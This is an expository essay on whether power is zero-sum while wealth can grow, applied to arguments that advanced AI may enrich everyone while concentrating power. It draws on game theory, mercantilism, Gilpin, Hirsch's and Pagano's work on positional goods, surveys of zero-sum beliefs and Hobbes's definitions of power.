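# Whether power is zero-sum while wealth is not, in debates on AI and distribution

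## The claim and the argument built on it

In debates about advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most or all of the work people are now paid to do, many writers contrast wealth with power. They argue that wealth can grow for everyone at once, since an economy can produce more this year than last, while power can only pass from one holder to another, since it is always held in relation to someone else. If both statements hold, a society could make all its members richer and still leave most of them with less say over what happens to them, and neither growth nor income support would make up for the loss.

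The contrast between power and wealth separates two worries that people often treat as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single entry for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Anyone who accepts the contrast should list the two separately, because a government could fix the distribution of benefits with taxes and payments without making power any less centralized.

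### The terms

"Zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people choose. It describes payoffs, the numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each player. A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs satisfy $u_1 + u_2 = 0$ at every outcome, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to some fixed number $c$. Two parties dividing 100 seats in a parliament, each caring only about its own count, play a constant-sum game with $c = 100$. Subtracting 50 from each party's count turns a 60–40 result into +10 and −10. This doesn't change either party's preferences between outcomes, so the constant-sum game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one.

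A change or interaction is positive-sum if the total grows, so that everyone can gain, as when two people trade and each prefers what they get to what they give up. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (2011), the political scientist James Read uses "variable-sum" for the wider case in which joint gains and joint losses are both possible.

Scholars of international relations make a related distinction between absolute and relative gains. The Open University's *China and the USA* explains that a state pursuing absolute gains measures its gains without regard to how other states fare. A state pursuing relative gains looks at whether it gained more than the other side. The Open University adds that caring only about relative gains makes every dealing zero-sum, because gains then become a ratio. If China's output grows faster than that of the United States, the American lead shrinks even though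 both economies grow.

Robert Gilpin, an American scholar of international relations, provides reasonable starting definitions of wealth and power. He defined wealth as anything that can generate future income, and borrowed Hans Morgenthau's definition of power as control over the minds and actions of other people (the reading notes in To Prove Nothing's *Gilpin* (2008) transcribe both). Wealth in this sense is a stock of assets, but writers on AI often use the word to mean income or consumption. The difference matters later, because a monthly payment raises income without transferring any assets. Morgenthau's definition covers power over others but leaves out the power to bring things about, which many theorists also count.

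### Zero-sum and win-lose

People also call goods zero-sum, but the term then means something different. The philosopher Yvette Drissen points out in *A Losing Game* that a good is zero-sum if its total amount is fixed, while a game is zero-sum if the payoffs cancel. A fixed supply does not guarantee that payoffs cancel, because payoffs depend on what the amounts are worth to the people who hold them.

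Drissen gives the example of two politicians, Ana and Ben, competing to lead their party. The supply is fixed because there is only one post. But if Ana has dreamed of the job all her life and Ben is lukewarm about it, she gains more satisfaction by winning than he loses. Gains and losses can be unequal even when feelings are set aside. When well-off households compete to have the largest house, they gain a little prestige, while prices rise across the neighbourhood and poorer households have to look elsewhere. One side may gain 5 while the other loses 1, or 10. Drissen therefore proposes calling such contests win-lose, since one side's gain always means a loss for the other, but the net result can be above or below zero.

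Power, unlike wealth, seems to come in a fixed total, so that when Ana is promoted, her share grows and Ben's shrinks by the same amount. Drissen grants that this is arguably right for power as pure rank, but objects that nobody holds power in that form. People hold specific abilities, such as making decisions in parliament or firing employees, and there is no particular reason to expect one person's gain in such abilities to equal another's loss.

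The objection seems sound, but it weakens the claim about power less than one might expect. The claim requires only that power be win-lose, meaning that whenever someone gains power, someone else loses some. This can be true even if Ana gained more than Ben lost. To refute the claim, a critic has to find a change in which someone gains power and nobody loses any.

Drissen's correction changes how one should judge a shift of power. If power were literally zero-sum, with gains and losses in wellbeing always cancelling, a utilitarian, who judges by total wellbeing, would be indifferent to any shift of power, however extreme. Alarm has to rest on the belief that the losers lose more than the winners gain, or that their losses deserve more weight. Someone who counts the wellbeing of the worse-off double would accept a shift that gives the strong +5 and the weak −1, since 5 − 2 leaves a surplus,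 but would reject one that gives the strong +5 and the weak −10.

After the leadership contest, Ben does the same job as before and stands lower only in comparison with Ana. Whether he has lost power or merely failed to gain it depends on the definition of power.

### From the mercantilists to Gilpin

Read notes that between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, many European statesmen and writers on trade believed a nation could gain either wealth or power only at the expense of others. Historians call them mercantilists. The economic historian Eli Heckscher collected their statements in *Mercantilism* (1935), and the statements express two different ideas.

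One zero-sum idea is that the world's total is fixed. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the minister of Louis XIV, reasoned in 1669 that about 20,000 ships carried all of Europe's trade, and that this number could not rise while populations and consumption stayed level. He concluded that England could add to its shipping only by reducing that of the Dutch. A year later he likewise argued that France could not add 20, 30 or 50 million livres to its stock of silver without taking the same amount from its neighbours.

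The other idea is that being rich means having more than one's neighbours, whatever the total. P. W. von Hörnigk, a writer in the German-speaking branch of the movement, put it in almost those terms in 1684. The English writer Roger Coke declared in 1675 that he would not mind if England had only a fifth of its treasure, provided this was more than the neighbouring nations had. Heckscher also singles out Coke as an author who rejected the fixed total, which shows that someone can believe wealth grows and still care only about having more than others.

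The same ambiguity affects power. A quantity can be win-lose because there is only so much of it or because it is measured relative to what others have, and the statement that power is zero-sum doesn't specify which. Enlarging the total would help in the first case, which is Colbert's, but not in the second, which is Hörnigk's.

In a 1948 essay, excerpted in Erasmus Forum's *Free Trade Truths* (2023), the economist Jacob Viner traced the mercantilists' mistake about wealth partly to an analogy with military power. In his account, they tended to identify wealth with money and took the world's stock of money to be constant, so a country could gain only if others lost. The analogy with military power, which Viner called "in truth a relative matter", then helped them conclude that a loss inflicted on a rival was as good as a gain at home. Heckscher similarly judged that weakening other countries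 is absurd if the aim is wealth but quite logical if the aim is political power. Viner and Heckscher differed over how far the mercantilists wanted power for its own sake, but both rejected the relative view of wealth without disputing that power is relative.

Economists gave up the zero-sum view of wealth during the eighteenth century. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that nations had been taught that "their interest consisted in beggaring all their neighbours". Viner thought that better analysis did less to lead Enlightenment thinkers to support free trade than moral revulsion at mercantilist reasoning, by which a famine abroad is as welcome as a good harvest at home. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2025) quotes Viner's passage but argues that this reaction also produced better analysis, above all Smith's.

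In *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), as Read quotes the book, Gilpin wrote that "the essential fact of politics is that power is always relative", and that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. Two states may both grow richer, but what matters most politically is how that growth changes their relative positions. Economics, in Gilpin's account, concentrates on absolute gains, and the ultimate defence of economic liberalism is that everyone gains over the long run.

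Writers on AI now draw almost the same contrast. The one large difference is that Gilpin was writing about states, which have armies and no government above them. Read finds a zero-sum view less surprising among states than in a working democracy, where rules bind the competitors. Applying Gilpin's statement to citizens, companies and governments inside one country needs further defence. Gilpin also separated wealth from power for the sake of analysis. According to the notes in To Prove Nothing, he thought the two were almost always intertwined in practice, with economic change constantly redistributing power and the powerful shaping the economy to suit themselves.

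### The four premises

Applied to AI, the contrast becomes an argument:

1. Total wealth can grow so that everyone has more.
2. One party's gain in power is another's loss.
3. Advanced AI will raise total wealth while concentrating the means of power.
4. Losing power harms people even if their consumption rises.

So growth and income transfers cannot make up for concentrated influence.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence that can replace human labour, argues against a familiar optimistic answer to mass unemployment. It describes two levels of that answer, one in which governments pay something like a universal basic income and another in which superintelligent AI that does what people want soon brings material plenty.

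Premise 1, a substantial concession to the optimist, is a claim about what is possible, and the economics behind it is fairly uncontroversial. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the wages of the workers it can replace and raises the wages of those whose work it complements. Because total output grows, a tax on the workers who gain can pay for transfers that leave everyone better off. The necessary tax starts at zero and rises as the replaced workers' wages fall. Without any transfer, those workers end up poorer for a time, so whether everyone gains depends on policy.

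The contrast between power and wealth depends on premise 2. Without it, people whose share of influence over collective outcomes fell might still have more power than before, just as a person with a shrinking share of a growing economy can have more income.

Premise 3 is a forecast that AI will both enrich the world and concentrate power, leaving a few people to make most of the decisions that matter to everyone. The first could happen without the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one reason to expect both: if labour's share of income shrinks, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, and other people will find it hard to win back relative influence by working.

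Premise 4 mixes a value judgement with a prediction. Some people hold that having no say is bad in itself, even for those who live comfortably. Others worry that those who hold the power will later take that comfort away.

If advanced AI raises two people's incomes from 50 each to 900 and 100, both become richer, but the second person's share of the total falls from one half to one tenth. That person loses no influence if influence depends on the amount of income, but loses four fifths of it if influence depends on the share of total income.

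The example also shows that income is constant-sum when measured in shares, because shares of anything add up to one. The difference between wealth and power must therefore lie in what a given amount lets its holder do. At unchanged prices, an income of 100 buys twice as much food and housing as an income of 50, whatever the other person earns, but someone who is outweighed nine to one in a decision may have no effect on the outcome.

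If the first person then transfers 100 to the second, they have 800 and 200. The second person now has four times the original income but still only a fifth of the total. Restoring equal shares takes a transfer of 400. Large enough transfers can therefore restore a lost share, so the claim that they cannot is false as arithmetic. The conclusion needs a premise beyond the four, either that real transfers will fall far short of 400, or that influence comes from things a payment does not transfer, such as ownership of the AI systems or the authority to decide each year whether the payment continues.

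## Which goods everyone can have more of, and which they cannot

Trade can make everyone richer even when nobody produces anything new. If one person has two coats and no boots, and another has two pairs of boots and no coat, both are better off after swapping a coat for a pair of boots.

Exchange also lets people produce more. Suppose one household can bake 24 loaves or sew 12 shirts in a week, while its neighbour can bake 8 loaves or sew 8 shirts. If each spends half the week on each task, the first makes 12 loaves and 6 shirts, and the neighbour makes 4 of each. If the neighbour only sews, and the first household bakes for three quarters of the week and sews for the rest, together they make 18 loaves and 11 shirts instead of 16 and 10, in the same number of hours. The first household can then trade 5 loaves for 3 shirts, which leaves it with 13 loaves and 6 shirts, and the neighbour with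 5 of each. Both gain, even though the first household is better at both tasks, because it gives up two loaves for each shirt it sews, while the neighbour gives up only one. Better tools and methods also raise output per hour, and most long-run growth comes from them.

The argument depends on both sides being able to refuse the deal. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) classifies slavery as zero-sum or even negative-sum, since the enslaver takes what the enslaved person has and no agreement creates value for both.

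The anthropologist George Foster proposed in the 1960s that many societies hold an "image of limited good", a belief that output is limited and that effort and exchange only move it around. In a small preindustrial society, this belief can be roughly accurate. If people want land, livestock, authority and social status, and technology barely changes, one group's gain is usually another's loss. Whether wealth is zero-sum therefore depends on what it consists of, and even in a modern economy some of it consists of things that nobody can make more of.

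### Land and other people's time

If every household's income doubles because farms and factories produce twice as much, every household can have twice as much bread, but not twice as much seafront. Everyone who wanted a house by the sea can now bid twice as much, so the price doubles and the same households get the houses. Resources in space might one day relax some physical limits, but they wouldn't add plots overlooking a particular bay.

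Human labour is another resource of this kind. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith described a fortune as a power of purchasing, which gives its owner command over other people's labour or over what that labour produces. Measuring either gives much the same result in an economy that never changes, but the two measures diverge as an economy grows, because each hour of labour produces more and more.

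If person $i$ has income $y_i$ and the hourly wage is $w$, the number of hours of other people's work that $i$ can buy is

$$h_i = \frac{y_i}{w}.$$

Someone who earns 100 an hour when the ordinary wage is 20 can buy five hours of ordinary labour with one hour's income. If all incomes double, to 200 and 40, an hour's income still buys five hours. A country with ten million workers who each work 1,600 hours a year can supply 16 billion hours of labour a year, however productive the workers are. A larger population would supply more hours but also contain more people who want things done for them. If every household wanted ten full-time servants, and each servant came from a different household, at most one household in eleven could have them.

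In 1958, the economist Roy Harrod distinguished "oligarchic" wealth, meaning satisfactions that only a minority can ever enjoy, from "democratic" wealth, which could be available to all. Tyssedal (2025) reports in *What is a positional good?* that Harrod's examples of oligarchic wealth included living in the most desirable part of New York, owning old masterpieces, and having mansions and private parks that need a large staff.

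Mechanisation can move a service into the category of goods everyone can have more of. A washing machine cleans clothes without a laundress, so growth helps people who want clean clothes but not people who want servants. Advanced AI would presumably do the same for many more services, but it would not increase the supply of human attention or deference.

The formula also shows that the result depends on incomes growing at the same rate. If the incomes of asset owners double while wages stay at 20, the owners can buy twice as many hours of labor as before. A flat payment, by contrast, narrows the gap. Doubling the incomes of 900 and 100 in the earlier example leaves the poorer person with a tenth of the total, and no better able to win an auction for seafront. Giving each person an extra 100 instead raises that share to a sixth.

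The contrast between wealth and power is therefore less sharp than it first appears. Buying an hour of someone's labour usually means directing what they do during that hour, which is close to Morgenthau's definition of power as control over other people's minds and actions. So one component of wealth, the ability to buy other people's labour, is already a form of power over them, and general growth leaves it unchanged. Premise 1 holds for goods whose supply can expand. These include most of what poor people lack, such as food, medicine and manufactured goods, so the premise is not trivial even with this restriction.

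### Hirsch's positional economy

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book centred on goods whose supply cannot grow. In the narrower sense of the term, a positional good is one whose worth to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Hirsch used the term more widely and never defined it clearly. Tyssedal concludes from the book that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

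Supply can be fixed for different reasons. Old Master paintings and natural landscapes are physically scarce because nobody can make more of them. A status symbol is socially scarce because making more copies destroys what people valued about it. Some goods lie in between. People enjoy an undiscovered tourist destination for its own sake, not because others lack it, but once enough people visit, it is no longer undiscovered, even if it is still beautiful. Hirsch thought the same of leadership, which he believed was less enjoyable when shared.

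These goods are called "positional" because their supply can't rise to meet demand, so access depends on one's position in the distribution of something else, usually income or qualifications. According to Hirsch, when growth lets more people compete for a good and access is unrestricted, the good becomes crowded, as when a suburb fills up and a newer suburb cuts it off from the countryside. Where property rights restrict access, as with leisure land, the good goes to whoever has the most money. For leadership jobs, employers screen candidates more strictly. If ten people want three attractive jobs and employers pick the best educated, giving all ten another degree means they need more education to compete for the same three jobs.

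Hirsch used this to explain why growth disappoints people. Once a society has met most basic needs, its members turn to suburban homes, superior jobs and status symbols, which growth cannot supply to everyone. Conflicts over distribution then return, even where people had hoped growth would make them unnecessary.

Competition for positional goods is only roughly zero-sum, as Tyssedal points out, although Hirsch called it a zero-sum game and later writers mostly followed him. If the supply of a good is absolutely fixed, a person can get it only by outbidding someone or taking it from them. But several of Hirsch's examples are only nearly fixed in supply. A suburb can usually take a few more houses and still be a suburb, a new road can ease congestion, and rewilding can create more nature. Hirsch's own analysis also implies that the competition as a whole is often negative-sum, since competitors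 spend time and money without creating more of what they are competing for.

For the claim about AI, "near-fixed in the medium term" is a weaker property than it may sound. Anyone who argues that not everyone can have more of a good should specify over what period and whether substitutes are available, because a fixed supply matters little if the supply of a close substitute can grow.

### Goods that people judge by comparison

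Economists today mostly use "positional good" as Robert Frank defines it, to mean a good that people value largely by comparing it with others of its kind. A suit made of good cloth may still be wrong for an interview if every other candidate wears a better one.

Frank's and Hirsch's classes overlap at the top of rankings, where, as Frank observes, arithmetic fixes the number of places. Access to the seashore fits only Hirsch's class, because its supply is fixed but people value it for the sea. Housing as a whole fits only Frank's, since its supply is not fixed but people judge their own house against others. Comparison can also matter to people who don't want to outrank anyone. For example, a pair of headphones may sound worse after someone has tried a better pair.

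The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define positional goods differently, as goods whose value to their owner depends on how much the owner has compared with others. Their examples are education, legal representation and means of political influence, which people want largely in order to win something else. Tyssedal regards these as tools for competing over positional goods in Hirsch's sense, such as good jobs or power. On this view, relative holdings of education or campaign money matter because the prize is fixed, and the prize would remain scarce even if everyone's holdings rose together.

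When people care about how they compare with others, everyone can end up worse off. Pagano and Vatiero (2018) show this in *Positional goods and legal orderings* with a game adapted from Frank. Two workers each choose between a safe job and a dangerous job with a higher wage. Suppose the safe job is worth 10, and the dangerous job pays 12 but carries a risk that each worker counts as a loss of 3, so it is worth 9. If workers care only about their own pay and safety, both choose the safe job.

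Now suppose that earning more than the other worker is worth an extra 2, and earning less costs 2.

| | Other chooses safe | Other chooses dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker chooses safe** | 10 | 8 |
| **Worker chooses dangerous** | 11 | 9 |

The table gives the worker's own payoff. Whatever the other worker does, the dangerous job is now worth one more than the safe one. Both therefore take it, so neither ends up ahead and each gets 9 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached.

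The payoffs from rank always sum to zero in this game. If the workers choose different jobs, one gains 2 and the other loses 2, and if they choose the same job, neither outranks the other. But their total payoff can be 20, 19 or 18, so the game as a whole is not zero-sum. Trade unions and safety rules that workers cannot bargain away can therefore help both workers. Frank favours a progressive consumption tax for a similar reason. Even if rank is zero-sum, some ways of competing for it are more destructive than others, and everyone can gain from an agreement to compete less.

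### Pagano's model

The economist Ugo Pagano makes the most explicit statement that wealth can grow while power cannot, in an undated draft titled *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*. He rejects Hirsch's wide definition of positional goods, arguing that a natural resort is scarce like any other economic good and that people could share it equally. Power and prestige are different because some people can have a positive amount only if others have a negative amount, as when one person dominates another.

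Pagano measures this with a fraction $t_{ih}$, the amount that person $i$ consumes when person $h$ consumes one unit:

- For a private good, $t = 0$. When one person eats a loaf, others get none of it.
- For a pure public good, $t = 1$. When one person enjoys clean air, others get the same amount.
- For a pure positional good, $t = -1$. When one person gets a unit of superiority, another gets a unit of inferiority.

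Intermediate values are possible, and Pagano expects them to be more common than the pure cases.

He illustrates the scheme with Robinson Crusoe. Until Friday arrives, Robinson is alone on his island, so he has no reason to distinguish private from public goods and can't consume positional goods at all.

| Type of good | Robinson | Friday |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public good | + | + |
| Private good used by Robinson | + | 0 |
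| Private good used by Friday | 0 | + |
| Positional good, Robinson on top | + | − |
| Positional good, Friday on top | − | + |
| Public bad | − | − |

To work out how much of each good a society should produce, Pagano adds a good $y$ that is always private and lets $x$ be the good whose type depends on $t$. The problem is to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility,

$$W = \sum_i \mu_i\, U_i\Big(y_i,\; \sum_h t_{ih}x_h\Big),$$

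subject to $T(x,y)=0$, which describes the combinations of $x$ and $y$ that the economy can produce. The weight $\mu_i$ states how much person $i$'s utility counts.

The solution uses two rates of exchange. A person's marginal rate of substitution, $MRS$, is the amount of $y$ they would give up for one more unit of $x$. The marginal rate of transformation, $MRT$, is the amount of $y$ that society must give up to produce that unit. At the optimum,

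$$t_{ii}\,MRS_i + \sum_{h\neq i} t_{hi}\,MRS_h = MRT.$$

Society should keep producing units of $x$ for person $i$ until the total value of the last unit to everyone it affects, counting harms as negative, equals the cost of producing it. Setting $t_{ii}=1$ and choosing values of $t$ for the other people gives the particular cases.

| Good | Condition for the best quantity |
|---|---|
| Private | $MRS_i = MRT$ |
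| Pure public | $MRS_i + \sum_{h\neq i} MRS_h = MRT$ |
| Positional between two people, such as master and servant | $MRS_i - MRS_j = MRT$ |
| Positional toward everyone | $MRS_i - \sum_{h\neq i} MRS_h = MRT$ |

Markets supply too much of positional goods and too little of public goods because buyers consider only their own benefit, not the effect on others. Suppose Robinson would give up 10 baskets of food for a unit of mastery over Friday, Friday would give up 8 to avoid it, and achieving it takes 3. Robinson goes ahead because 10 exceeds 3, but the net value to the two men is only 2, so the island is worse off by one basket. Now suppose a signal fire, which is a public good, is worth 2 baskets to each man and takes 3 to build. Neither man builds it alone, although together they value it at 4.

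Pagano attributes both errors to missing markets. Robinson's net gain from mastery is 7 baskets and Friday's loss is 8, so in principle Friday could pay Robinson 7.5 baskets to give up the plan, and both would be better off. But such a payment looks a lot like protection money. It would make the outcome efficient while rewarding Robinson for being able to threaten Friday, so domination does harm beyond the excessive spending on it.

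The medieval towers of San Gimignano in Tuscany are a real case of overspending. According to Pagano and Vatiero, the town's families built about 80 of them to display their power and wealth, though the towers were unfit for living in or for defence. Only one could be the tallest, however much the town spent. Vatiero adds in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods* that the builders left gaps about a brick wide between towers. Sharing a wall would have been cheaper, and he thinks the gaps were meant to keep towers too expensive for poorer families.

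### What "zero-sum" means in the model

Pagano writes that power and status, unlike wealth, are zero-sum goods because the more of them some people consume, the larger the negative amount others consume. He is adding up quantities of these goods, which Drissen distinguishes from the payoffs people get from them. In the example above, mastery is worth +10 to Robinson and −8 to Friday, so their payoffs sum to +2 even though the quantities of mastery sum to zero.

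Vatiero explicitly distinguishes how much of a good someone has from how much they enjoy it, and notes that someone might enjoy a negative amount, as a masochist might enjoy being deprived of power. He then assumes that positive amounts are always pleasant and negative ones unpleasant, and calls the result a zero-sum game in utilities. This assumption gives the two sides' utilities opposite signs but doesn't make them equal in size, so it doesn't establish that the game is zero-sum.

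Another problem arises with more than two people. Vatiero defines a positional good as one whose total consumption adds up to zero, but Pagano's good that is positional toward everyone does not meet this condition. With five people, one unit for the winner means −1 for each of the four others, and the sum is −3. For the total to be zero, each of the others would have to receive only −1/4. It is hard to say whether a dictator of four people holds four times as much power as a master of one servant, or whether each subject is under only a quarter as much power as the servant. The model gives no way to decide, and "zero-sum" is exact only for two people.

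Pagano assumes that power is positional, and his model does not prove it. He sets $t=-1$ at the start because he takes having power to mean exercising it over someone who undergoes it. If power also includes the ability to do things together with others, $t$ could be zero or positive for some kinds of power. The model shows only that if a good is positional, people will spend too much competing for it.

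A good can also be positional toward some people and public toward others. National security is a textbook public good, since all citizens share it. But when one country's security makes a rival less secure, $t$ is $+1$ for compatriots and $-1$ for the rival's citizens. A citizen who considers only the benefit to compatriots will think the country spends too little on defence, while someone who considers both countries may see a wasteful arms race.

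Pagano, both alone and with Vatiero, argues that legal rights have a similar structure. One person's right is another's duty, and an official's power to change someone's legal position makes that person liable to have it changed. Owning a house places duties mainly on people nearby, who must not enter it, while a patent restricts everyone in the countries where it applies, even people who would have discovered the same thing independently. Knowledge is a public good, since one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Pagano therefore finds it paradoxical that exclusive ownership of knowledge limits other people's liberty more than ownership of land does.

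This matters for premise 1 because wealth in Gilpin's sense is a stock of assets, and an asset is partly a right to exclude others. Even if output grows for everyone, people cannot all have exclusive control of the same invention or machine. They can own it jointly, but each then has a share in decisions about it instead of exclusive control.

### Agrarian and industrial societies

Pagano uses the model to contrast two types of society, drawing on the social theorist Ernest Gellner. In agrarian societies, birth mostly fixes a person's power and status, which in turn determine access to wealth and education. Those at the top block anyone whose new wealth might upset the ranking. People have little reason to innovate or save, so the society accumulates too little wealth and may stagnate.

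In industrial societies the direction reverses, and people acquire power and status by acquiring wealth and education. This gives them a strong motive to produce, which never runs out because wealth acquired for position helps only until others catch up. Although a person can enjoy only so much wealth, the desire to be ahead of a rival who has the same desire has no limit. Pagano therefore expects such societies to accumulate too much capital and schooling.

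Pagano concedes that the contrast may be too schematic to explain why some countries develop and others do not. But if it is even partly right, growing wealth and fixed power are harder to treat as separate matters. The contest for fixed positions would be one cause of growth, and some of the resulting wealth would be a cost of the contest. Not all of this accumulation is waste, because factories built by people who wanted to outrank their neighbours still make useful things. The model does not settle the empirical question of how much of it people would have chosen without the contest.

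Selling rank can also be profitable. Xiao (2024), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, models a seller whose customers care about how their consumption compares with that of others, with applications including luxury goods, priority services, education and organisational hierarchies. The seller can secure at least half of the maximum possible revenue by offering a single good. Dividing people into those who have the good and those who lack it may therefore earn much of the revenue that a finer system of ranks would.

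### How much people care about rank

The best-known evidence comes from Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, who in 1998 published a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, the respondent earns \$50,000 a year and others earn \$25,000. In the second, the respondent earns \$100,000 and others earn \$200,000. Prices are the same in both, so respondents could buy twice as much in the second world but would rank lower in income. About half chose the first.

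Answers varied a great deal from good to good. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes the 1998 finding that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time the least. In a 2005 follow-up, the same researchers found health and safety among the least positional, which fits the assumption in the game above that workers compare wages and neglect safety. Respondents also made more positional choices about goods, such as eating at restaurants, than about bads, such as unpleasant dental procedures. Age, gender and income did not significantly affect answers in that study, though other research quoted by Overcoming Bias found that women care more about relative income and consumption than men do.

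Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2007. In their Swedish sample, income and cars were strongly positional, and leisure was much less so, if at all. Pagano and Vatiero cite this study as evidence that people want a car larger than the average, not just one large enough for their needs.

These choices are hypothetical, with nothing at stake for the respondent. It is also unclear why people choose the lower income. They may enjoy being ahead, or they may expect the richest bidders to get the best schools and houses, despite having been told that prices are the same. The first reason supports Frank's account and the second supports Hirsch's. The split answers suggest that at least a large minority would count a doubling of everyone's income as a gain, and that many others would first want to know what happened to their relative position.

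### How far people see the economy as zero-sum

Caring about rank is different from believing that the economy is zero-sum. Chinoy and colleagues measured the belief among about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked respondents how far they agreed with four statements, on a five-point scale:

- When one ethnic group in the country gets richer, other groups generally lose out.
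- If people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- If one country makes more money in international trade, the other generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others.

The most common answer on income classes was "agree". Respondents were somewhat less likely to see ethnic groups' gains as zero-sum, and on trade they tended more toward "neither agree nor disagree". Answers to the four statements were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.57, which Chinoy and colleagues interpret as a sign of a general outlook. The average on their combined index, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.51, so the American public is divided on premise 1.

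People who grew up during faster economic growth seem to think in less zero-sum terms. Older Americans, who grew up when incomes in the bottom half of the population were rising quickly, are less zero-sum than younger ones. Age alone might explain that, so Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to compare people of the same age who had lived through different growth rates. People whose countries grew faster during their first 20 years gave less zero-sum answers. The effect is modest, with an extra five percentage points of annual growth during those years estimated to lower the answer by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

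People with a more zero-sum outlook tend to support more redistribution and tighter limits on immigration. A person can agree that the rich gain at others' expense without being ignorant of economics. They may be thinking of houses rather than bread, or may doubt that the rich made their money through voluntary exchange. The index's four statements cover gains and losses in income, wealth and trade, but not power, so the survey can't show whether people who accept that wealth grows also think that power does not.

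### Many ladders

If people want rank, a society could offer more rankings. Someone in the bottom half of the income distribution may be the best chess player in town or the most respected member of a church. With 100 people and 100 activities, each activity still has only one first place and an average rank of 50.5, but each person could come first in a different one. If everyone cares most about the activity they do best in, all 100 can feel successful. In Pagano's terms, every contest still has $t=-1$, but the winners value their gains more than the losers mind their losses.

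*Polycentric status contests* (2026) uses a model to argue that markets tend to break up the worst positional goods into competing hierarchies, eliminate some positional goods, and turn damaging contests for status into more useful contests for prestige, while governments often prop up a single dominant hierarchy. Henderson, in *some status games are worth playing*, also considers competition over expensive cars and handbags wasteful but far from the worst kind, and would rather people compete for those than for the role of "voluntary thought police". He draws on a paper by the economist Roger Congleton on how status games affect outsiders.

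The existence of many hierarchies is a good objection to the view that status must make half of any population miserable, but it has limits because people also rank the hierarchies themselves. Pagano and Vatiero quote Plutarch's story that Julius Caesar, passing a small village, said he would rather be first there than second in Rome. Caesar knew that Rome was the greater prize, and he could be first in the village only if the villagers were willing to rank below him.

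Splitting a contest can also help those already on top. Sanesi (2026) models a society where the poor compete for status with the middle class in one place, while the middle class competes with the rich in another. When the poor compete harder, the middle class has to spend more to stay ahead of them and has less left for competing with the rich, who can then keep their lead while spending less.

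Adding hierarchies can give more people prestige, but it does not create more decisions that bind everyone. This limit on power matters more for the argument about AI. A chess player can ignore golf rankings, but joining a different club does not exempt anyone from a tax law. Federalism and emigration give people some choice of who rules them, and a local council may give someone a real say over local matters. But ranking first in something else does not make up for having no say in a decision that binds everyone.

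## Whether the definition of power makes it zero-sum

People can defend the premise that one party's gain in power is another's loss by examining how power has shifted in families, companies and states. They can also argue that the premise is true by definition, because "power" means something one person can have more of only if another has less. If that is right, no evidence could count against the premise.

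Whether the second defence works depends on what the speaker means by power. *Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, alone or with others, as when a surgeon can remove an appendix. *Power over* is the ability to get others to do, accept or undergo something, as when an officer can send recruits on a march. Everyday English mixes the two, and Read notes that the broadest definition in the *Oxford English Dictionary* does too. This causes no trouble in physics. In John Locke's example, fire can melt gold and gold can be melted by it, but the fire doesn't gain at the gold's expense, because only agents who want things can gain or lose.

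### Power as ability

In *Leviathan* (1651), excerpted in *Hobbes on Power*, Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". This is "power to", and the means he listed include strength, riches, reputation and friends. Read (1991) points out in *Thomas Hobbes* that nothing in the definition requires anyone else to lose. Two farmers who each dig a well both have better means to a future harvest. Hobbes counted friends as power because they are "strengths united", so two people who become friends can both gain power.

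Hobbes called natural power the "eminence" of someone's faculties, and he thought the sciences were a small power because few people can recognise them. If eminence means standing out, natural power is comparative, and a population whose members all became twice as strong would have no more of it than before. The philosopher Sandra Field argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (2014) that all power in *Leviathan* depends on how other people behave, since even a gifted scientist can do little if the neighbours thwart the work. But power can depend on other people without being gained at their expense.

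Peter Morriss took the ability view furthest in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). By Read's account, Morriss treats power as "power to" and reserves the phrase "power over" for people whose main aim is to kick others around. He concludes that power is never constant-sum, although one person can sometimes gain it only if another loses it. Read reached a similar view in a doctoral dissertation, *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988). If power means mainly the capacity to carry out one's intentions, everyone's power can in principle rise together, and the obstacles are practical.

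Read later criticized Morriss's treatment as too quick, because the hard question is how one person's power over another affects what the other has the power to do. This seems right, since a prison guard's power over a prisoner consists largely of things the prisoner can't do, such as leave, and classifying the guard's power as an ability doesn't change that.

### Power as advantage

Hobbes had written something very different in *The Elements of Law* (1640). There he held that one person's power hinders another's, so that what counts as power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". If $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure the strength of two people, their power in this sense is

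$$E_A = p_A - p_B, \qquad E_B = p_B - p_A,$$

and $E_A + E_B = 0$ whatever their strengths. This definition makes the premise true, and even makes power exactly zero-sum.

Even a purely comparative definition, on which A's power is the amount by which A's strength exceeds B's, makes power zero-sum only if power can be negative. Suppose A has a strength of 10 and B has 6. If power can be negative, A has a power of 4 and B has −4, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. If B instead counts as having no power, A can train up to a strength of 12 and gain 2 while B loses nothing.

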